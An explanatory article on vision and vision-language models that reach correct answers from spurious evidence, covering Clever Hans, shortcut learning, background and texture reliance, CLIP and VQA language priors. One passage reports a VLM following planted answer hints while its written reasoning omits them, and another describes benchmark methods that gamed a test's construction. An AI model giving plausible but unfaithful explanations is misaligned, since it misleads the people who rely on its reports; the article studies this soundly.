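# Right answers for the wrong reasons: faulty rationales behind correct predictions in vision models

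## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

A computer model that labels photographs, or answers questions about them, can reach the correct answer from evidence that should have no bearing on the question. Researchers describe such a model as right for the wrong reason, and they often name the failure after Clever Hans, a horse owned by the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten. In the early 1900s, von Osten exhibited Hans in Germany as able to read, count and do sums, with the horse tapping out his answers with a hoof. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

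The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments on the horse in October and November 1904, which he described in *Clever Hans* (1911; German original 1907). He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he put up cards with numerals that nobody present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated each sum knowing the result.

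Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which the questioner stood in view and in 6% of the 35 in which he did not. Hans watched the questioner and never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting. The questioner unknowingly leaned slightly forward after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked his head up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders had nearly hidden the horse's reliance on sight. In 39 of 108 trials with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signs.

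Hans did answer correctly, even for strangers when his master was absent, but he was not doing the arithmetic that spectators credited him with. More performances in the courtyard would not have exposed this, because the questioner ordinarily knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. That required tests in which the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see him.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) defines the Clever Hans effect in machine learning as strong performance that comes from unintended features that happen to correlate with the right labels in a dataset. One of its examples is a system that detected Alzheimer's disease in speech recordings with nearly 100% accuracy, using only the silent segments. The same thing is also called a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that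 does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They attribute people's surprise at shortcuts to a tacit assumption that a system that performs like a person also works like one.

### Models, questions and scores

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". It learns its decision rule from a training set of correctly labelled pictures. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input and usually answers in text. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice form of VQA, in which each item consists of an image, a question and a set of answer options, one of which is correct. The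 model scores a point if it chooses the correct option.

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. Developers measure it on a test set, which consists of pictures held back from training. They commonly split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so test-set accuracy measures how well the model does on new pictures of the same kind as the ones it was trained on.

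A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that estimates how much each region influenced the prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses a method that works backwards from the model's output and gives every pixel a relevance score, so that the scores add up to the output. The paper applies it to two classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a public set of 9,963 photographs. For one horse picture, the map for a neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the map for an older kind of classifier highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag.

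### The four cases

A prediction can be right or wrong, and so can the evidence behind it, which gives four combinations. For example, a vision model might be shown a photograph of a road junction and asked what colour the traffic light is. The light is red, a queue of cars waits with brake lights on, and a pharmacy sign glows green across the street.

| | Right evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|
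| **Correct answer** | "Red", from the lit lamp of the traffic light | "Red", from the brake lights of the queue |
| **Wrong answer** | "Amber", from the lit lamp, whose colour the low sun has washed out | "Green", from the pharmacy sign |

Accuracy counts both answers in the upper row as correct and both in the lower row as wrong. Yet the model that misread the lamp was using the part of the picture that determines the answer, while the model that relied on the brake lights has a defect that its score does not show. A few seconds later, when the light has turned green but the drivers have not yet moved, a model that relies on the lamp answers "green", while one that relies on the brake lights still answers "red". *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends that any visual test require a model's behaviour to change when the decisive evidence changes, and that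 scoring separate correct use of that evidence from coincidence.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), an early use of the phrase in machine learning, applies it only to models whose learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. The paper proposes a training penalty to encourage such models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024) makes correct predictions with correct rationales an explicit goal for large pretrained models. This combination, the upper left cell, is called double correctness.

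The cells describe single predictions better than they describe whole models. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the older classifier's heatmaps for all the horse pictures, they found that it used four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the source tag in upright pictures, and detecting the tag in wide ones. The neural network, whose evidence for horses looked sound, recognised some aeroplanes by the blank padding the software had added at the image's edges. Ross and colleagues also trained a network on small artificial images that two different rules could sort equally well, and under a wide range of training settings it used a blend of both rules.

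### The evidence behind an answer and the explanation given for it

"Reason" has two meanings here, and much confusion in the literature comes from conflating them. The internal rationale is the evidence in the input that the prediction depended on. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses "rationale" in this sense. The stated rationale is the explanation that a model writes for its answer. *Doubly Right Object Recognition* (Mao, Teotia and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark on the four combinations of right or wrong prediction and right or wrong rationale, but its rationales are sentences that the model selects as fitting the picture, so a "right" rationale may not be the evidence that the classification depended on.

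An internal rationale is correct if the evidence bears on the question, as the lamp does. A stated rationale is correct if what it asserts about the image is true and supports the answer. A stated rationale is faithful if it matches the internal one, whether or not either is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

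Suppose the model that relied on the brake lights explains its answer with "The top lamp of the signal is lit red." This is true of the photograph and a good argument for the answer, and most readers would accept it. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the model did not use the lamp to reach its answer. A faithful explanation, such as "The cars have stopped with their brake lights on", would have revealed the defect.

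The heatmap of the source tag was, as far as anyone can check, a faithful explanation of the second sort. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

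Current VLMs provide examples of the opposite case, where the explanation reads well but omits what influenced the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download, pictures of coloured polygons and asked about the colours. They took 50 pictures on which the model had been right without help and added marks that endorsed a wrong option. The model chose the endorsed option in 44 of them, and in 40 of those its written reasoning did not mention the marks. In one case it described a purple octagon as red, as if it had seen that colour in the picture. The effect varies widely between models. Qwen3.5-9B, a later member of the same family, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 pictures and left them out of its explanation in 2.

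Marks that endorsed the correct option also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score, from 50 to 91 out of 100, so the model did not reach at least 41 of the correct answers without them. An explanation of any of those 41 that cited only the polygon's colour would have been true of the picture but would have left out the marks that changed the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. People cannot detect the problem by reading the explanation carefully, because if they understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation.

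An explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

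*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test the faithfulness of explanations indirectly, through proxies. It adds that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it somewhere.

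### Why a test score cannot tell the cases apart

In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like. A person would have gone by shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules (position, shape and pixel count) fit the training pictures and pass a test on pictures of the same kind.

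A little probability makes the point general. Let *f* be a model that goes by shape and *g* one that goes by position, and let accuracy be the probability that a model labels a picture from a given source correctly. The two accuracies can then differ by no more than the probability that the models disagree on a picture from that source:

|accuracy(*f*) − accuracy(*g*)| ≤ P(*f*(x) ≠ *g*(x))

If shape and position always occur together in the source, the right-hand side is zero. A larger test set does not help, because it only measures more precisely a quantity that is the same for both models.

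The link between position and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the dataset but not in general. The link between source tags and horses was another. A random split puts tagged horses in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier can score well on the test by reading the tags. The rules give different answers only under a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets in use. Ross and colleagues deliberately created a shift by adding a grey patch to a corner of each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. Without patches, the same kind of network had scored 96% on its test pictures.

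A test on changed data can still miss a shortcut that the changes were not designed to expose. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes models that had similar accuracy on familiar data but behaved differently on shifted data, and it warns that high accuracy on the shifted data may itself be accidental. At the road junction, photographs of drivers who are slow to move off on green would expose the model that relies on brake lights, but a model that answers "red" whenever there are pedestrians on the crossing would still pass.

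## How training leads image models to rely on the wrong features

Training an image classifier means searching for the model that makes the smallest average error on the training pictures. For *n* pictures x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimise is

average loss(*f*) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where *f* is the model and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. Neural networks need a smoother penalty, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right label.

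The only data in the training loss are images and their labels. Nothing in them specifies that the label "cow" refers to the animal and not the meadow. The model can lower the loss by using any pixel pattern that correlates with the label, and an incidental pattern lowers it as much as an essential one that predicts the label equally well.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cows and camels, where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 5% on sand, and the percentages are reversed for the camels. A rule based only on the ground ("grass means cow") is right on 95% of the pictures. A rule based on the animal's shape is right on 90% of the pictures, whatever the ground, because some animals are half hidden or face away from the camera.

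| | Usual background | Unusual background | Average in training | Average when the background is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Shape rule | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The background rule's average error is five points lower than the shape rule's. But in a place where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, the background rule does no better than chance, while the shape rule works as well as before.

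In this example, a model that uses both cues can't be more accurate than the background rule alone, provided the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background. The two rules then disagree on 14% of the training pictures, with the background right in 9.5% and the shape in 4.5%, so the most accurate policy is to follow the background whenever the cues conflict. A smooth penalty would still reward lower confidence in those cases, but the model's answer would be the same. Following the shape becomes the better policy only when the shape rule is more accurate than the background rule. If the shape rule were 97% accurate, the cues would conflict with the shape right in 4.85% of the pictures and the background right in 2.85%.

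The average conceals all this because unusual pictures are rare. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test pictures into groups, one for each combination of label and incidental feature (here cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand), and take the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy(*f*) = min over groups *g* of accuracy(*f* on *g*)

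The background rule scores 0% by this measure and the shape rule 90%.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. ResNet-50, then a standard image network, reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test pictures, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. Accuracy on a group as rare as waterbirds on land could fall from 100% to 60% and lower that average by less than half a percentage point.

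The network had labelled every training picture correctly, including those 56. So a few counterexamples in the training data do not force a network to stop relying on the background. With enough adjustable parameters, it can fit the exceptions one by one and learn little from them that carries over to new pictures. The dataset is still in use, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a version with corrected labels.

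### Why networks take the easier feature

In the cow example, the training data favoured the background, but often they do not. A bird's body is usually enough to tell a gull from a woodpecker, and a network that used it well would outperform one that relied on the background. Networks use the background anyway, partly because of how training proceeds.

Training makes many small adjustments to a model, each in a direction that lowers its current loss. A feature that is easy to compute begins to lower the loss within a few steps. Once that feature has brought the predictions for most pictures close to the correct labels, those pictures have little effect on later adjustments, which leaves little pressure to learn a harder feature. The Waterbirds results fit this account. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the training pictures instead of 300, average accuracy was already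 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The network had first learned something very like the background rule, and it learned some of the birds' features later.

This tendency to settle on the simplest sufficient feature is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. When the experimenters scrambled the complex features, the networks still separated the classes perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scrambling the simple feature lowered the score to about 0.5. The networks had used only the simple feature, and this held across several architectures and training methods.

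Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" had no general and rigorous definition, so earlier experiments used partly synthetic pictures, where the features were easier to identify. Their own proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than any in practical use. In photographs, it is harder to tell in advance which feature will be simple for a network to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tracked two shortcut labels on Waterbirds and found that the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. The network learned a shortcut more readily when it matched the true label more closely, so ease of learning and predictive strength are not independent in practice.

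*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that many researchers credit the bias towards simple rules with making networks generalise at all, since without it a network that can fit anything would be no more likely to learn a smooth rule than a convoluted one. But the bias does harm when the simple rule relies on an incidental feature. The paper adds that it can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of pictures is harder for the model than another.

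Image models can learn to rely on texture instead of shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) edited a picture of a cat to give it the skin of an elephant. People classify such pictures by outline. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. The network may have come to depend on texture because it is visible in any small patch of a picture, whereas an outline has to be assembled from distant parts. The architecture did not force this reliance on texture, since the same network learned to use shape when it was trained on redrawn versions of the ImageNet pictures, in which texture no longer indicated the category. Unlike a source tag, the texture of elephant skin is a real feature of elephants,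 and it is disputed whether a feature that people neglect counts as a wrong one.

### Equal scores, different features

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained on the same pictures often end up with different faults, even though simplicity bias suggests they should have the same ones. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Such a procedure does not favor a model that uses the intended features over one that does not, so incidental details determine which one it produces.

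They distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where a model that uses the desired features can't get the best test score, as with the 90% shape rule. More training on the same data will then reliably produce the wrong model. When a problem is underspecified, a good model may be among those with the top score, but the training procedure may or may not return it. The star-and-moon problem of Geirhos and colleagues was underspecified in this sense.

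D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7% and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated one. Thirty versions of a much larger model, first trained on 300 million other pictures, showed a similar pattern. They averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures.

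Two copies of ResNet-50 also disagreed, on average, on 16% of ordinary test pictures. They disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and settings. Part of the increase comes from which categories of object ObjectNet includes, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary pictures in the categories the two sets share, but the ObjectNet rate is still about twice that.

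All 50 copies lost most of their accuracy on pixelated pictures, as they would if they shared a bias, but they differed in how much they lost, which must come from the seeds. So the two explanations are compatible. This kind of stress test shows that models process pictures differently, but not which features each one uses. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the model or edit the suspect feature.

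### Tags, water and backgrounds

Researchers discovered the source tag on the horse photographs by looking inside the classifier that used it. In the test by Lapuschkin and colleagues, this older classifier and a neural network that did not use the tag were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100 on the benchmark's usual measure. The tags had been in the public dataset for almost a decade before anyone noticed them. Many of the untagged horse pictures came from show-jumping events and had hurdles in view, so a classifier could use the tags and hurdles to recognise a large share of the horses without relying much on the animal.

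The older classifier also relied on misleading cues for other objects. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it classified the picture as an aeroplane. The neural network still detected evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. The older method divides each picture into fixed areas, which makes it easy to rely on whatever usually appears in one of them. The neural network had already trained on ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and several breeds of cat, so it had detectors for animals before it trained on the smaller dataset and relied less on the tags.

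Backgrounds are a more general case than tags, because nearly every photograph has one. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone classified 40–50% of complete pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The background therefore carries a good deal of information about the label, and a network trained to minimize average error can reduce that error by using it.

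To measure how much ordinary networks relied on the background, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto the background of another picture, either from the same class or from a class chosen at random. Both versions have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. Accuracy was 13–22 points lower with random-class backgrounds for networks trained on only the nine classes, and 6–14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet. ResNet-50, for example, dropped from 89.9% to 75.6% after the narrower training and from 82.3% to 76.3% after the broader training.

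Xiao and colleagues could not explain why broader training helped. Finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more pictures of the same nine classes hardly changed it. When they trained a network on pictures with randomly assigned backgrounds, its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15%, close to chance, and its accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points. This is good evidence that the dependence on backgrounds came from their correlation with labels in the training data, though the network also did somewhat worse on unedited pictures.

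For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network name the background's class. That figure is a worst case because they searched for misleading backgrounds, and random ones misled the network far less often. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy extracted more information from backgrounds but were less easily misled by them, which left open the possibility that raising ImageNet accuracy further would gradually solve the problem.

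### What large-scale pretraining changed

Since 2021, many systems have started from a model that someone else trained on a vast collection of pictures without hand-made labels. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, a VLM that learned to match 400 million web pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picking the closest match. This doesn't require a small labelled dataset, so there is no particular set of source tags for the model to learn. But training still minimises an average error, now over pairs of pictures and captions, and anything in a picture that helps to find the right caption will lower that error.

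Image models may learn to rely on writing in the picture. An early version of CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar, and Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues traced much of the similarity to a logo in the lower left corner of both (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). A classifier built on CLIP told eight kinds of truck and van apart with 85.0% accuracy. When they inserted the logo into every picture, its accuracy fell to 80.5%, while that of a comparable network trained on labelled pictures fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Disabling the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy on the pictures with logos back to 85.0%.

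Two other pretrained models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, ignored the logo but relied on people in pictures of fish. They learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the frame is enough to do that, even when the picture is labelled as a fish. On fish pictures that contained people, with the classes rebalanced, BarlowTwins's score fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such faults stem less from the data than from the training objective, since models with different objectives went wrong in different ways. They say their results are the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in models trained without labels, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every model it tested, all of which were designed to spot unusual pictures.

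The evidence on CLIP and backgrounds is harder to interpret. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs and found that it was right on about 42% of spiders photographed against a beach, which is worse than guessing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added visual noise to only the background of loggerhead turtle pictures. CLIP's accuracy fell 53.8 points from 84.6%, while ResNet-50's fell 73.8 points and another conventionally trained network's fell 30.8. Each result covers a single category, chosen because its background was a known problem.

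Researchers disagree about what the results of CounterAnimal, a broader test, show. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the set contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with typical backgrounds and those with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) confirms that every CLIP model in the original study scores more than five points lower on the unusual pictures. But for some models the gap barely changed when the experimenters isolated the animal from its surroundings, so the background cannot be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the loss to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. This objection is serious because the two halves of CounterAnimal consist of different photographs, and a polar bear on grass may also be further away or partly turned.

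In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted the same cut-out ImageNet objects into many of 1,137 scenes, each with its original object removed. They ranked the pairings by how differently a group of trained classifiers represent the object's category and the scene's. Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as object and scene became less related, and was 9–19 points lower for the most remote pairings than for the closest. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular objects and scenes. However, measuring relatedness with a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve, and in a minority of scenes, mostly man-made ones, unrelated objects were easier to recognise.

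In their controls, the models' accuracy was 12–16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs, so the object supplied most of the evidence. When shown scenes without the object, six representative models still named its category 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. In one of the models, Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many small regions of the picture pointed to the correct object but the final answer named something else. In 98.7% of these cases, the right category was among the model's top five.

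Larger models resist spurious correlations better on some tests. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists them better than simple classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and that larger versions of CLIP resist them better still, although text in the picture remains a weakness. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 publicly available CLIP-type models and found that the benefit of size depends on how many shortcuts are present at once. The rank correlation between size and accuracy, which is 1 when the larger model always does better and 0 when size makes no difference, was 0.68 on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It was 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on celebrity faces, where hair colour goes with gender. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object (such as a traffic light or a cow)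 can mislead the model about the type of car, it was 0.05.

ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three of the models scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% in their worst UrbanCars group. This is underspecification on a larger scale, though these models differed in more than their seeds. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average, but the effect was not consistent, with 12 improvements and 13 declines.

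The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection, citing a 25-point advantage for models trained on one curated collection over those trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. But models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, averaged 62.0%, the same as those trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered collection of the same size. The comparison leaves out proprietary models and any with more than 3.6 billion parameters, so it does not show how the largest current systems behave.

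Researchers can measure worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars because its designers planted the two shortcuts and know which pictures contain them. Nobody has that information for a model trained on billions of captioned web pictures. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding out which spurious correlations a VLM has learned as a problem that is still open. Most existing methods start by looking for pictures on which the model does badly at a defined task, so they need both a task and a way to score it.

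## Answering questions about images from the wording alone

In visual question answering, researchers can test for a shortcut without knowing what it is by withholding the image and measuring how much of the score remains. A model that receives only the question is called a blind model. Whatever it scores above chance comes from the language prior, which is what a model can guess about the answer from the wording alone. Researchers worked out most of this between 2015 and 2022 on small models built for the task, and now run the same test on current vision-language models.

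Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the first large dataset for the task, which researchers now call VQA v1. It has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Paid workers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, with instructions to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only questions that require the image. Ten other workers answered each question, and a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave it:

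accuracy = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

A model given only the question scored 50.4%, and adding the image raised this only to 57.8%. On questions beginning "Is there", the image made almost no difference (86.5% without it and 86.4% with it). People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it. The question-only model therefore used more than common knowledge, such as the usual colour of bananas. It had also learned patterns specific to this dataset, which the people guessing had never studied.

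*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%. One cause is that the people writing the questions could see the picture, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. But *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) reports that in a companion set of clip-art scenes, "no" scores 98% on questions beginning "Are there leaves on", because people tended to ask about leaves when the trees were bare.

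Models that did receive the image behaved similarly. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested three models on 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 different images. The simplest model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions, and the best did so on 40%. Some of this repetition is legitimate, since "What covers the ground?" appears in the dataset only with snowy scenes. The models also made little use of much of the question, giving the same answer from the first half of its words as from all of them 40–49% of the time.

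### Two images for every question

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no questions of one type, and the answer to 800 of them is "yes". A blind model, which sees only the question, scores 80% by always answering "yes". If every question is then given a second, similar image for which the opposite answer is correct, any blind model scores 50%, because it must give the same answer to both images in a pair. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the blind model scores 0%.

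Balancing also makes it easier to see how much a model gains from using the picture. A model that reads the picture correctly half the time and otherwise answers "yes" scores 90% on the original questions, only 10 points above the blind model. On the balanced questions it scores 75%, 25 points above the blind model.

Zhang and colleagues did this for yes/no questions about the clip-art scenes, where workers could change the answer by moving or altering an object. Their blind model's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 66.0%. They attribute its still scoring above 50% to partial credit on questions where workers disagreed, though about a fifth of the balanced test also lacked a usable partner scene. Their best model that used the images scored 68.1% on single questions after training on the original data and 74.7% after training on balanced data. The difference was much larger for pairs of scenes,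 where it got both right 9.8% of the time after the original training and 34.7% after the balanced training.

Photographs are harder to alter, so Goyal and colleagues paired each original with a similar photograph instead. They showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of question and image. When models trained on the old data were tested on the new data, the blind model's accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and that of MCB, the winner of the field's 2016 competition, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The blind model's drop can only come from the changed answers, but MCB's may also reflect harder pictures, since the two images in a pair look alike. Retraining MCB on a balanced set of the original size raised its accuracy to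 56.1%, and retraining it on the full set, about twice as large, raised it to 59.1%.

The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the usual answer has few exceptions, as with the colour of bananas. In about 9% of cases, the new image had the same answer as the old one. If 22% of the questions in the example above had no partner image and "yes" was still right for 80% of those, always answering "yes" would score 53.7%. Open questions remained less balanced, since a second image adds only one alternative to a common answer such as "tennis".

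### Different answers in training and testing

The training and test questions in VQA v2 still had similar answer frequencies, so any prior left in the training set also helped on the test set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by re-sorting the data into new training and test sets, called VQA-CP (for "changing priors"). The researchers grouped questions that had the same first few words and the same answer, and put each group entirely in one set. In the version made from VQA v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They arranged the groups so that training covered nearly all the words in the test questions and about 95% of the test answers, though often under other types of question.

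In the example, the 800 "yes" questions might go into training and the 200 "no" questions into the test. A blind model that learned to answer "yes" would then score 0%. Real models' scores also fell sharply. Each score below comes from a model trained and tested on the same version of the data.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 35.1% | 32.1% | 8.8% |
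| Blind model | 48.2% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN, a widely used model | 55.9% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 61.0% | 59.7% | 36.3% |

MCB's lead over the blind model grew from 12.7 points on VQA v1 to 20.4 on VQA-CP, so MCB did get information from the images. But much of its score on the earlier tests came from the prior.

Hudson and Manning (2019) object in *GQA* that VQA-CP may unfairly penalise models for learning something true about their training data. When other information is missing, the most common answer is a reasonable guess, for people as well as for models. This is a good defence of a model that answers "white" for a dog it can barely make out, but it is weak if the dog is plainly black, and VQA-CP scores do not distinguish the two cases.

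### Methods that fitted the test

Methods designed for VQA-CP soon raised the test score of a standard model from about 39% to as much as 52%. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argued that many of these methods exploited the way Agrawal and colleagues had built the test. Because each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, an answer that is common in training for a given question type is rare in the test, and vice versa. In the example, a blind model that learns "yes" in training and then answers "no" in the test scores 100%.

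Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the image and reads only the first few words of the question. It picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on the yes/no questions in the VQA-CP test and 49.3% on the number questions, while the best published methods in their comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. It scored almost zero on all other questions.

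Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP came without a validation set, the separate data normally used to compare settings, so most developers chose settings by test score. They also retrained their models on VQA v2 before checking that a method still worked on ordinary questions. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in that dataset, so inverting their frequencies changes little.

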